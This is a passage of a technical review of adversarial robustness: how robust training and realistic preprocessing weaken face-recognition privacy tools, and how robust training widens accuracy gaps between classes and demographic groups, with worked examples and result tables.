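To evade a robust model, a person has to make a change five to seven times as large, which is more likely to be visible. Users of Fawkes or LowKey would probably need an even larger one, because they compute the change on a surrogate model and it loses some of its effect on the real target. When the limit applied to the total change across the picture instead of to each pixel value, the required change was only about two to three times as large.

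Adversarial training seriously reduces accuracy. With the CosFace loss, it raised errors on ordinary pairs from 3 to 138 in 1,000. The best adversarially trained recogniser in the benchmark reached 91.3% accuracy. A company searching millions of faces could hardly use such a system by itself, but it could keep one as a backup to an accurate recogniser, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with theirs.

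Other experiments found smaller losses. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) reports that adversarial training with a budget of eight levels lowered a face recogniser's clean accuracy from 98.94% to 96.17%. Accuracy under an attack of that size rose from 0% to 75.53%. With a budget of 16 levels, clean accuracy fell to 90.64%. In *FaceGuard* (2020), Deb, Liu and Jain adversarially trained the recogniser FaceNet with a simple one-step attack, and its clean accuracy fell from 99.13% to 98.27%. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) describes the loss as a continuing problem that newer methods, including adversarial weight perturbation, have reduced.

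Adversarial training does not always help the company. Deb and colleagues tested ArcFace on about three million pairs in which one of six attacks had altered a photograph. They set the threshold so that the system wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs of different people. ArcFace matched 34.27% of the altered photographs to the right person without a defence and 11.23% after adversarial training. The training also lowered its match rate on ordinary pairs from 99.82% to 96.42%. The researchers think the training restricted the embeddings too much, which made people harder to tell apart. Some of the attacks also warped the face or changed only parts of it, unlike the pixel changes that adversarial training normally uses.

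Removing the perturbation worked much better. Deb and colleagues built a system that detects altered photographs and subtracts an estimate of the perturbation before passing them to the recogniser. The match rate rose to 77.46% on altered photographs and stayed at 99.81% on ordinary pairs.

Adversarial training was similarly weak against an early protection tool. *Face-Off* (2020) reports that adversarial training raised a recogniser's accuracy on photographs protected by the tool only from 41.49% to 48.59%, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs. None of these four experiments included Fawkes or LowKey. Together, the experiments suggest that adversarial training makes protection harder when the image changes resemble those used in training, but that a company has better options for identifying people who use a known tool.

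Researchers continue to build such tools, including Yahn and colleagues' FaceCloak, which needs only one photograph of a person. It generates eight synthetic pictures of the face in different poses and lighting, then computes a single perturbation that works on all of them. The user can add this perturbation to any later photograph without further computation. Most pixel values change by at most 8/255, but the limit rises to 32/255 around the eyes, nose and mouth and in finely detailed areas, where noise is harder to see. Against six recognisers, FaceCloak prevented a correct first match for 81% to 88% of photographs on average. Yahn and colleagues also tested it after blurring, added noise, JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast, but not against a recogniser trained to resist it. They acknowledge that it is not a complete solution.

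### How ordinary preprocessing weakens protection

Success rates like these may also be too high for a reason unrelated to robust training, because tests often omit a step that working systems perform. Before recognising a face, a working system finds it in the photograph, locates five points such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, rotates and scales the picture to put these points in standard positions, and cuts out the result. In November 2026, Parlayıcı and colleagues examined 13 protection methods published between 2021 and 2026. Only one, TIP-IM from 2021, clearly included this alignment in its tests. Most of the others shrank the whole photograph to the recogniser's input size or cropped a simple box around the face.

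The researchers protected 1,000 photographs with two attacks and ran the same files through both kinds of preprocessing. The first attack, MI-FGSM, is a standard method that can change any pixel value by up to 16/255. The second, from their earlier work, puts more of the allowed change on the face. They set the thresholds separately for each kind of preprocessing so that 1% of pairs of different people would match.

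Realistic preprocessing cut MI-FGSM's success rate from 54.8% to 24.4%, removing more than half of its protection. The face-weighted attack's success rate fell from 92.9% to 86.0%, a loss of 7% of its protection. Both tests used the same recognisers without retraining, so preprocessing alone caused the losses.

Most of the drop in success after alignment came from resampling. The photographs were 256 pixels wide, and most of the recognisers take a picture 112 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole photograph to that width takes a sample about every 2.3 pixels. Alignment instead shrinks a region about 199 pixels wide, so the samples are about 1.8 pixels apart and fall in different places. MI-FGSM had tuned its changes to the first set of positions. Shifting those positions alone, by half a pixel of the smaller picture, lowered its success rate by up to 55.5 percentage points. The face-weighted attack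 lost at most 3.5 points because its changes were smoother. Cropping had little effect and lowered the success rate by 4.7 points for MI-FGSM and 0.4 for the face-weighted attack.

The remedy is to include the alignment step when computing the perturbation, so that the program optimises the picture the recogniser will receive. The table shows success rates for the original four recognisers and for three modern ones that neither attack used as a surrogate.

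| Attack and recognisers | Whole photograph | Realistic preprocessing | Realistic preprocessing, perturbation computed through alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, original four | 54.8% | 24.4% | 74.6% |
| Face-weighted, original four | 92.9% | 86.0% | 98.2% |
| MI-FGSM, modern three | 40.9% | 1.9% | 47.3% |
| Face-weighted, modern three | 75.5% | 35.1% | 83.9% |

On the modern recognisers, MI-FGSM lost nearly all its protection and the face-weighted attack lost more than half. Computing the perturbation through alignment restored the lost protection in every case. Tests on Face++, a commercial service, confirmed that the usual whole-photograph test is misleading. It had predicted 72.0% protection for one set of MI-FGSM photographs, but the actual figure was 13.1%, close to the 13.0% predicted by the realistic test.

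The 56% figure falls to 36% if MI-FGSM prepares its input the way each surrogate's developers intended. The main test also compared each protected photograph with its original, which a real database would seldom contain. When Parlayıcı and colleagues compared the protected photographs with other photographs of the same person, MI-FGSM still lost 27.5 percentage points.

These results do not show how much protection Fawkes and LowKey lose, because neither was tested. LowKey may lose less, since its designers already computed perturbations through alignment in 2021, a practice that largely disappeared from later work. TIP-IM, whose designers had also used aligned faces, succeeded 42.9% of the time under realistic preprocessing, compared with 17.8% on whole photographs, so the usual test had ranked it unfairly low. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' objection still applies to better-optimised perturbations,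 because a company can train on them or wait for a recogniser that resists them.

### Who counts as the adversary?

In the standard terminology, a person who alters a photo to avoid recognition is the attacker, and the company trying to identify them is the defender. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues use these terms but point out that the defender is the one trying to invade someone's privacy.

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that siding with a system's attackers or its defenders has political consequences. Using face recognition as their main case, they warn that defences against adversarial attacks can help those in power suppress dissent and block outside investigation of their systems. For example, a government could use a robust recogniser to identify protesters who had altered their photographs. A person might also use another kind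 of attack, membership inference, to find out whether a company trained a model on their data without consent. They suggest that efforts to address human rights abuses in the commercial spyware industry could guide similar measures for machine learning.

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, looked for these assumptions in 88 papers on adversarial attacks and defences. They read the statements about wider effects that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had asked authors to write in 2020. They judged that 62 papers treated robustness as good in itself, whatever the system was for, and only 11 did not. They also judged that 38 presented attackers as bad and defenders as good, 8 rejected that view, and 42 took no clear position.

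The counts support the complaint about robustness better than the complaint about attackers. Fewer than half of the statements explicitly treated every attacker as hostile, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the field does. The statements are also weak evidence of what people believe, because 58 of them mainly repeated the paper's conclusions. Still, only 13 mentioned any harm to society other than security problems. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) has since proposed a research field devoted to useful attacks, on the condition that they introduce no new harm to society.

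One reply is that fragile recognition also hurts people. Yang and colleagues point out that face recognition now controls payments and automated border gates, where an impostor who fools the system can steal money or cross under another name. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) report in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* that generated faces passed the identity checks of popular dating apps, which could help criminals run romance scams. A more robust recogniser would protect the ordinary users these attacks harm.

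Developers cannot easily protect against impersonation without also making it harder for people to avoid recognition (dodging), because adversarial training makes both harder by about the same amount. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the standard method raised the image change needed to about 10.2 levels for impersonation and about 10.3 for dodging. Adversarial training may also make the faces in a recogniser's training data easier to reconstruct.

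The other reply, from Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, is that the tools give a false sense of security. Some cautious people who would otherwise have kept their photographs offline may post them because they trust the tool, and will then have less privacy than before. They also cannot check whether the protection works, because they have no access to the company's recogniser. A perturbation may still defeat a company that uses an old recogniser and does not try to adapt, but users cannot know which companies those are or when they will change. The researchers conclude that people need laws restricting face recognition, because no change to a photograph can protect it from recognisers that do not exist yet.

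## Why does robust training serve some classes worse than others?

Adversarial training usually widens class-wise disparity, the gap in clean or robust accuracy between the categories a model predicts. One robust network from 2021 correctly classified 93% of unaltered car photographs but only 65% of cat photographs, although its training set had equal numbers of both. Adversarial training optimizes average performance under attack, and a network can often improve that average by misclassifying more examples from a class that is hard to distinguish from the others. Newer training methods protect the weakest class better while lowering the average only slightly. But a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with one of the best of these methods still misclassifies about two-thirds of the attacked images in its weakest class.

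A class is an answer the network can give, such as "cat", while a social group is a set of people in the data, such as older people, who may appear in many classes. Closing the gaps between classes may therefore leave the gaps between groups unchanged. Gaps between classes can still be dangerous, because an attacker can concentrate on the weakest class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car whose weakest class is "human".

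### Cats and cars

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu et al., 2021) compared ordinary training with PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer network and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained network had 93% clean accuracy and 67% robust accuracy on cars, but 65% and 17% on cats. The table shows a more detailed breakdown from the same paper, and its figures differ slightly from these.

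| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

The ordinary network had a robust accuracy of 0% in every class, so adversarial training made every class more robust, but it helped cats much less than cars. The harm to cats is clearer in clean accuracy, which fell by 23.5 percentage points for cats and 4.3 for cars.

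Part of the wider accuracy gap between classes may follow from lower accuracy overall. Adversarial training roughly tripled the error rate for both cats and cars, and tripling a large error rate adds more percentage points than tripling a small one. Xu and colleagues raised this objection and answered it with a mathematical example in which the gap grows although average accuracy barely changes.

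### The same weak classes in different networks

Benz and colleagues compared accuracy between classes in six image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, using many network designs. For each network, they measured how far each class's accuracy was above or below the average, then scored how similar these differences were across networks, with 1 meaning an identical pattern. Ordinary networks of different designs scored above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. Five adversarially trained ImageNet networks scored above 0.92.

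Ordinary and robust networks tend to be weak on the same classes, but the accuracy gaps between classes are larger in robust networks. On CIFAR-10, the weakest class was about 9 points below average in clean accuracy after ordinary training and about 30 points below after adversarial training. Xu and colleagues found similar gaps in a larger network, on photographs of house numbers, and with randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of each image.

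Benz and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to similarities between classes, because it depends more on the dataset than on the network. Their networks often mistook cats for dogs and dogs for cats, at similar rates. On CIFAR-100, most mistakes were between related classes. The researchers also trained networks on images built to contain mainly robust features or mainly non-robust ones. The differences between classes appeared in both cases, so reliance on non-robust features does not explain them.

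### A worked example with two classes

Suppose each picture is a single number x. Class A follows a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and class B follows one with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The classes are equally common, but B is harder because its examples vary more. The model chooses a threshold t and answers "A" below it and "B" above it. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the error rates are:

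> error on A = 1 − Φ(t + 1)
>
> error on B = Φ((t − 1)/2)

The average error is lowest where the two curves have the same height, which gives 3t² + 10t + 3 = 8 ln 2. The solution between the two means is t = 0.238. The model then misclassifies 10.8% of A (1 − Φ(1.238)) and 35.2% of B (Φ(−0.381)).

Now suppose an attacker can shift any x by up to 0.5. The attacker pushes A's examples to the right and B's to the left, so the class means become −0.5 and 0.5. The equation becomes 3t² + 5t + 0.75 = 8 ln 2, and the best threshold moves to t = 0.681. On unaltered examples, the model misclassifies 1 − Φ(1.681) = 4.6% of A and Φ(−0.160) = 43.7% of B.

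| Error rate | Ordinary threshold, 0.238 | Robust threshold, 0.681 |
|---|---|---|
| A, unaltered | 10.8% | 4.6% |
| B, unaltered | 35.2% | 43.7% |
| Average, unaltered | 23.0% | 24.2% |
| A, attacked | 23.0% | 11.9% |
| B, attacked | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Average, attacked | 33.9% | 32.7% |

The gap on unaltered examples grows from 24 to 39 points, while the average error rises by about one point. The gap grows because A's examples are packed closely together. At the old threshold, the attacked curve has a height of 0.304 for A and 0.198 for B, so moving the threshold slightly to the right gains about three correct classifications in A for every two it loses in B. The robust threshold lowers the average error under attack only slightly, and it raises B's error with or without an attack.

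Xu and colleagues prove the same result for any number of features, as long as the attack is too small to bring the two means together. Adversarial training then always lowers the clean error of the compact class and raises the clean error of the spread-out class. Real networks only partly match this result. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, cars and ships lost some accuracy too.

Some classes can also lose more accuracy under attack because they resemble each other, even if all classes are equally spread out. If two classes have means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, the best threshold is 0 with or without an attack, so clean accuracy stays the same, but a shift of 0.5 raises the error rate from 15.9% to 30.9%. If the means are −3 and 3, the same shift raises it only from 0.1% to 0.6%. The same perturbation budget therefore raises the error rate more for cats and dogs, which look alike,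 than for classes that don't closely resemble any other.

### Unequal class sizes and extreme values

CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of examples in each class, but most real datasets don't. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) analyses two classes of different sizes that follow bell curves of the same shape. It shows that robustness generally makes the classifier rely on a worse mix of features, which lowers accuracy on both classes. Robustness also strengthens the classifier's bias toward the larger class.

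The bias is easy to see with a single feature. Let both classes have a standard deviation of 1, with the larger class centred on −μ and the smaller one on μ, and let the larger class be R times as common. For an attack of size ε, the best threshold is:

> t = ln R / (2(μ − ε))

As ε rises from 0 (no attack) towards μ, the threshold moves further into the smaller class. With μ = 1 and R = 2, the ordinary threshold of 0.35 gives error rates of about 26% on the smaller class and 9% on the larger. At ε = 0.5, the threshold doubles to 0.69, and the clean error rates become 38% and 4.5%. In an example from Hu and colleagues with 52 features and a class ratio of about 7 to 1, ordinary training misclassifies less than 0.1% of each class. Robust training raises the smaller class's error rate to 50% and leaves the larger class's below 0.1%.

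The result depends on the data following a bell curve. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often. Under a bell curve, a very high value is overwhelming evidence for the class with the higher mean. Under a Cauchy distribution, the two classes' curves have almost the same height far from the centre, so even an extreme value is weak evidence. If the larger class is common enough, the best classifier always predicts it, so robust training cannot widen the gap.

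If the classes are far enough apart, robust training narrows the gap between their error rates. Suppose two Cauchy classes have centres at −3 and 3, and the one at −3 is twice as common. Training against an attack of size 1 moves the best threshold from 0.57 to 0.43, closer to the midpoint between the classes. The clean error on the smaller class falls from 12.4% to 11.8%, and the clean error on the larger class rises from 8.7% to 9.0%.

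Experiments on real images gave mixed results. Hu and colleagues trained classifiers on pairs of classes with size ratios of 2, 5 and 10 to 1. On handwritten digits, adversarial training widened the accuracy gap between the two classes, and widened it more when their sizes were more unequal. On CIFAR-10, it added almost nothing to the gap at ratios of 5 and 10, because normally trained classifiers already got nearly every example of the smaller class wrong. All the classifiers had at most two layers, so the results may not apply to larger networks.

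### Larger perturbation budgets

A larger training budget can make the weak classes less robust while average robustness improves. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 with four budgets. They tested each version with FGSM, a one-step attack, allowing it to change each pixel value by up to 16/255.

| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average, all ten classes |
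|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.89% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.74% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.42% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.26% |

Robust accuracy rose by 28 points on ships but fell by about four points each on cats and deer. This fits the worked example, where a larger attack moves the threshold further into the harder class.

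Ma and colleagues measure unfairness by the variance of robust accuracy across classes. This variance rose with the training budget in all their tests, but under stronger attacks the rise is partly an effect of the measure. Against a 20-step PGD attack of the same size, the network trained at 4/255 classified only 3.34% of images correctly on average, so accuracy could vary little between classes. At a training budget of 16/255, the average was 23.92%. If the standard deviation across classes is divided by the average, inequality between the same two budgets falls from 0.79 to 0.52 under this attack but rises from 0.39 to 0.48 under the one-step attack.

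The paper also contains a theorem that adversarial training produces more unequal robust accuracy than ordinary training. Hu and colleagues report serious errors in its proof, but these do not affect the experiments.

### Weights and margins for weak classes

The simplest remedy is reweighting, or counting mistakes on weak classes more heavily in the training loss. After each pass through the data, Benz and colleagues raised the weight of every class with below-average accuracy by 0.05 and lowered the others by the same amount. In an adversarially trained network, this narrowed the gap between the weakest class and the average robust accuracy from more than 30 points to about 15. Much of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on the other classes. Robust accuracy on cats rose by about 7 points, but the average fell from 48.8% to 40.2%.

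A developer who cares most about one class, such as pedestrians, can give it a large fixed weight. Benz and colleagues tried this with cats in an ordinary network. A weight of 10 raised accuracy on cats only slightly, from 83.7% to 84.1%. A weight of 100 raised it to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%.

Xu and colleagues found why reweighting does little to improve robustness. They split a class's robust error into its clean error, the share of images the network misclassifies without an attack, and its boundary error, the share it misclassifies only when attacked. When they gave extra weight to the boundary error for deer, that error fell but the clean error rose. Training with a larger perturbation budget for deer lowered the boundary error without raising the clean error.

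The Fair Robust Learning method therefore adjusts both the weights and the budgets. It starts from a robust network, measures each class's error on images held back from training, and raises the weight or budget of any class that exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance, such as 5 points. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy in the weakest class rose from 17.3% to 30.5% under PGD. Average robust accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.3%, but average clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.0%. On photographs of house numbers, both averages improved.

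Xu and colleagues capped the larger budgets at 16/255, but changes of that size can sometimes alter what a photograph shows. The method could therefore cause excessive invariance in the classes it is meant to help.

### Balanced attacks, worst-class objectives and softer labels

Another approach changes the attacks used in training. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, observed that some classes take fewer attack steps to misclassify than others, and that attacked images tend to be assigned to a few particular classes. Their method stops each attack near the point where the network's prediction changes. It trains on the last version of the image that the network classifies correctly and the first that it gets wrong, and encourages the network to spread its predictions for both evenly across the classes. They report that accuracy in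 the weakest class improved by 5 to 10 points.

A worst-class objective replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-performing class. One such method, WAT, repeatedly shifts weight toward the classes with the highest losses during training. DAFA, a related method, sets weights and perturbation budgets according to which classes resemble each other. For example, it can raise robustness on cats by lowering it on dogs.

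Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, changed the labels instead. A soft label gives most of the probability to the correct class and a little to the others. In a first experiment, they gave the correct class a probability of 0.95 for examples from hard classes and 0.65 for examples from easy ones, instead of 0.8 for all. In the two hardest classes, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average over all classes stayed at about 52%. Their full method takes the soft labels from a larger robust teacher network. During training, it sharpens the labels of classes with above-average errors and softens the rest.

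They also compared the main remedies on the same 18-layer network under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 84.03% | 46.44% | 16.80% |
| TRADES | 81.45% | 48.17% | 25.90% |
| Weights and budgets (Xu and colleagues) | 82.29% | 46.54% | 28.10% |
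| Balanced attacks (Sun and colleagues) | 86.72% | 48.18% | 20.70% |
| Worst-class objective (WAT) | 81.07% | 45.97% | 29.50% |
| Weights and budgets by class similarity (DAFA) | 82.12% | 48.05% | 29.00% |
| Robust teacher, labels not adjusted by class | 82.94% | 51.25% | 25.50% |
| Robust teacher, labels adjusted by class (Zhao and colleagues) | 83.04% | 50.25% | 31.00% |

Every remedy looks good next to PGD training, the usual baseline, but so does TRADES, which has no fairness component and raises the weakest class by 9 points over PGD. The remedies for fairness add at most 5 points to that. Balanced attacks do worse than TRADES, although Sun and colleagues built their method on TRADES. The fairest baseline for the 2025 method uses the same kind of teacher with unadjusted labels. Against that baseline, the method gains 5.5 points in the weakest class and loses one point on average. CIFAR-10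 has only 1,000 test images per class, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

CIFAR-100 is much harder. Average robust accuracy in the weakest tenth of its classes was 2.3% with PGD training, 3.2% with TRADES and 5.6% with the method from Zhao and colleagues. WAT reached 3.8%, which still leaves those classes almost undefended, and its average clean accuracy was only 46.0%, compared with 57.2% for PGD training.

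Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* that a class can have high robust accuracy on training images but low robust accuracy on test images, so weighting classes by their training results can favour the wrong ones. They instead penalise the spectral norm of the confusion matrix, the table of how often the network mistakes each class for each other class. The spectral norm is a single number that measures the table's overall size. This penalty improved results for the weakest class even in networks that were already among the most robust.

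The gaps can also grow when developers compress a robust network for use on phones and similar devices. *FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that learn from a robust teacher using synthetic images because the original training data is unavailable. The small networks had the same weak classes as the teacher but much larger gaps between classes. Generating more synthetic images of the weak classes and spreading the attacks evenly across wrong answers raised accuracy on the weakest CIFAR-10 class by 6.4 points under AutoAttack.

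### An audit of robust networks

Leaderboards usually give one robust accuracy for each network, which hides its weak classes. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, offer a way to check a finished network class by class without attacking it. For each image, they calculate:

> score = √(π/2) × (the network's confidence in the correct label − its highest confidence in any other label)

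If the result is negative, the score is 0. The score is a lower bound on how much an attacker must change the picture in total, so its average over the images of a class shows how well protected that class is. The researchers computed these averages for 22 networks from RobustBench, 17 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the CIFAR-10 networks and "dog" in the other 4, while "car" was the strongest in 10.

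Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust networks tend to treat classes more unequally. This holds for their main measure, the difference between the highest and lowest class scores. But they also calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality and which takes the average into account. By that measure, more robust networks tend to treat classes more equally, as these four networks show.

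| Network | Robust accuracy | Highest minus lowest class score | Gini coefficient | Lowest class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 82.32% | 0.333 | 0.135 | 0.283 |
| CIFAR-10, third least robust | 67.68% | 0.200 | 0.309 | 0.031 |
| ImageNet, most robust | 38.14% | 1.231 | 0.299 | 0.009 |
| ImageNet, least robust | 25.32% | 1.126 | 0.454 | 0.000 |

In both pairs, the more robust network has the larger range of scores across classes, but its scores are more equal relative to their average, and its weakest class is better protected. Calling it less fair because of its range would mean preferring a network in which every class does badly.

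The scores also depend on how confident a network is, which makes comparisons between networks unreliable. The CIFAR-10 networks with the smallest and largest ranges, 0.11 and 0.43, have similar robust accuracies of 73.66% and 72.91%, yet the second network's lowest class score is above the first one's highest. Comparing classes within one network is safer and still reveals serious weaknesses. Two of the ImageNet networks have at least one class with a score of 0, so the method guarantees no protection for images of that class.

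## Does robust training widen gaps between demographic groups?

Robust training can widen or narrow the gaps between demographic groups, depending on the data and on how researchers measure the gap. In a November 2026 experiment, a model that predicted who had a high income predicted "high" more often for men than for women. Robust training barely changed that gap and kept an attack from widening it much. But the share of high earners the model correctly identified fell more for women (from 49% to 40%) than for men (from 62% to 58%). Few experiments have measured such effects on real groups of people.

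There are three separate questions: whether some groups are easier to attack, whether robust training changes decisions on ordinary inputs, and whether it changes decisions under attack. Accuracy gaps between classes such as cats and cars can't be used to answer any of them.

### Two measures of group fairness

Suppose a lender offers credit to anyone a model predicts is a high earner. The table gives invented counts for two models applied to the same 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

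| | Model A, men | Model A, women | Model B, men | Model B, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| High earners predicted "high" | 180 | 50 | 120 | 70 |
| Low earners predicted "high" | 70 | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| Everyone predicted "high" | 250 | 70 | 150 | 150 |

The demographic parity difference is the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions. Model A gives a positive decision to 25% of men and 7% of women, a difference of 18 percentage points. For model B, the difference is 0.

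The equal-opportunity difference is the gap between two groups in how often people who deserve a positive decision get one. Here, those people are the high earners. Model A correctly classifies 60% of high-earning men and 50% of high-earning women, a difference of 10 points in men's favour. Model B correctly classifies 40% of the men and 70% of the women, a difference of 30 points in women's favour.

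A model that made no mistakes would have an equal-opportunity difference of 0 but a demographic parity difference of 20 points, because a larger share of men than women are high earners. The appropriate measure depends on whether the lender should accept that income gap as a basis for decisions.

### Are some groups easier to attack?

Two classifiers can make identical decisions but differ in how equally they protect groups from attack. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two classifiers that label every point correctly but place the boundary between classes differently. An attacker with a fixed budget can change the first classifier's answer for 70% of one group but only 30% of another. With the second classifier, the attacker succeeds on 30% of both groups. An audit of the classifiers' decisions alone would not detect this difference.

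The researchers call such a gap robustness bias. For each group P, they calculate:

> I(τ) = the share of P that the network classifies correctly and that lies more than τ from the decision boundary

They then compared the area under this curve, over all distances τ, with the area for everyone else. Nobody can compute the exact distances for a large network, so they used two attacks to estimate upper bounds and randomised smoothing to estimate lower bounds. They checked these methods on a simple model whose distances they could calculate exactly. Each attack correctly showed whether a class or group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 of 151 cases, and smoothing did so in 101.

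In the main test, six networks predicted people's age groups from UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, sex and race. By the smoothing measure, predictions for people labelled "black" were less robust than those for others in every network, and predictions for people labelled "asian" were more robust. In the simple model, photographs of women were not noticeably easier to attack than photographs of men on UTKFace, and the gap was minor on Adience, another collection of faces.

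Some of the racial gap may be a gap in ordinary accuracy, because the measure counts anyone the network misclassifies without an attack as not robustly classified. The networks were right only about 70% of the time. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that predicting age from a face is a flawed task and that the dataset's labels oversimplify race and gender.

The networks had received no adversarial training, so the experiment shows that groups can be unequally protected without it, not that robust training makes the inequality worse. Some of the inequality came from pretraining on ImageNet. The five networks pretrained this way already showed robustness bias after one pass through the face data. The sixth, trained from scratch, showed almost none at that stage, but its accuracy was still close to chance.

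A developer can reduce the gap by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes it. In an earlier version of the paper, Nanda and colleagues report that this narrowed the gap for people labelled "black", while accuracy fell only from 66.25% to 65.52%. Mousavi and colleagues (2023) report that adversarial training makes robustness more unequal between parts of a dataset, and they propose a retraining method to correct this. Their datasets include MNIST and CIFAR-10, so those results do not concern social groups.

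### Decisions about income

The first evidence on group decisions suggested that robust training was harmful. In 2021, Sooksatra and Rivas tested it on Adult, a widely used dataset of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Adversarial training increased unfairness on a measure based on equalised odds, according to *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026). Equalised odds requires equal opportunity and an equal rate of undeserved positive decisions in both groups. Rivas also said in a keynote at a NeurIPS event that adversarial training lowers several measures of fairness.

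Rivas and Frank returned to the same dataset in November 2026 and found a more mixed result. They used 45,222 records and two models: logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a small neural network with one hidden layer. They did not give the models each person's sex, which the dataset records only as male or female, but used it to compare the results.

The attacker could change six numerical fields, including age, years of education, capital gains and weekly working hours, but not categories such as occupation. In the strongest test, it could change each field by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The attack used in training was weaker: it took ten steps of 0.01, so it could change a field by at most 0.1. The researchers repeated everything three times with different random seeds, which also changed the split between training and test data.

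The table shows the average differences in percentage points. A positive number favours men.

| Model and test records | Parity difference, ordinary training | Parity difference, robust training | Equal-opportunity difference, ordinary training | Equal-opportunity difference, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, unchanged | 18.95 | 18.48 | 12.21 | 17.32 |
| Logistic regression, attacked | 23.85 | 19.18 | 13.98 | 16.06 |
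| Small network, unchanged | 18.64 | 18.30 | 7.99 | 8.74 |
| Small network, attacked | 24.22 | 18.89 | 6.42 | 9.87 |

On unchanged records, robust training had almost no effect on the parity difference, but it raised the equal-opportunity difference by about 5 points in logistic regression and by less than 1 point in the small network. The share of high earners that logistic regression correctly identified fell by about 9 points for women and 4 points for men.

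The attack widened the parity difference by 4.91 points for ordinary logistic regression and by 0.70 points for the robust version, so robust training removed 85.7% of the increase. For the small network, it removed 89.5%. But in both models, the equal-opportunity difference under attack was larger after robust training. In logistic regression, robust training raised the share of high earners recognised under attack for both groups, but more for men (from 49.2% to 54.9%) than for women (from 35.2% to 38.9%).

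The equal-opportunity difference varies widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 4 to 5 points. Much of this variation comes from the choice of test records, since the same seed gave the largest difference under both kinds of training. Comparing the models seed by seed is therefore more informative. Under the strongest attack, robust training widened the difference in all six comparisons, by 0.85 to 3.77 points. The direction seems consistent on this dataset, but six comparisons based on three splits of the same data are weak evidence about other datasets.

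Predictions about men were also easier to attack. In the ordinary logistic regression, the attack overturned 18.85% of correct predictions about men and 6.31% of those about women. Robust training cut these figures to 3.33% and 0.69%. The gap narrowed from about 12.5 percentage points to 2.6, but attacks on the robust model were almost five times as likely to succeed for men as for women.

### Adding a parity budget

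Because robust training left most of the parity difference in place, Rivas and Frank added a limit on it. Let q be the average probability of a high income that the model gives to men, minus the average it gives to women, on attacked training records. Their method requires q² to be at most τ, which they call the budget. This parity budget is separate from the perturbation budget ε. With τ = 0.015, for example, the two averages can differ by at most √0.015, or about 12 percentage points. The training loss becomes:

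> adversarial loss + λ · (q² − τ) + (μ/2) · (the amount by which q² exceeds τ, if any)²

After each pass through the data, the program raises λ if the model is over budget and lowers it, to no less than 0, if the model is under. It also doubles μ if the excess is still more than a quarter of its previous size. The penalty therefore strengthens only while the model is over budget.

The budget limits the gap between groups' average probabilities, but their decisions can still differ widely. If a model gave every man a 51% chance of a high income and every woman 49%, q would be only 2 points, but a 50% cutoff would give every man a positive decision and every woman a negative one. The researchers therefore also measured the decisions.

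The next table shows their results under the strongest attack. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on low earners, so guessing scores 50%. The differences are again in percentage points, and a negative number favours women.

| Parity budget τ | Logistic regression: balanced accuracy | Parity difference | Equal-opportunity difference | Small network: balanced accuracy | Parity difference | Equal-opportunity difference |
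|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.88% | 19.18 | 16.06 | 74.20% | 18.89 | 9.87 |
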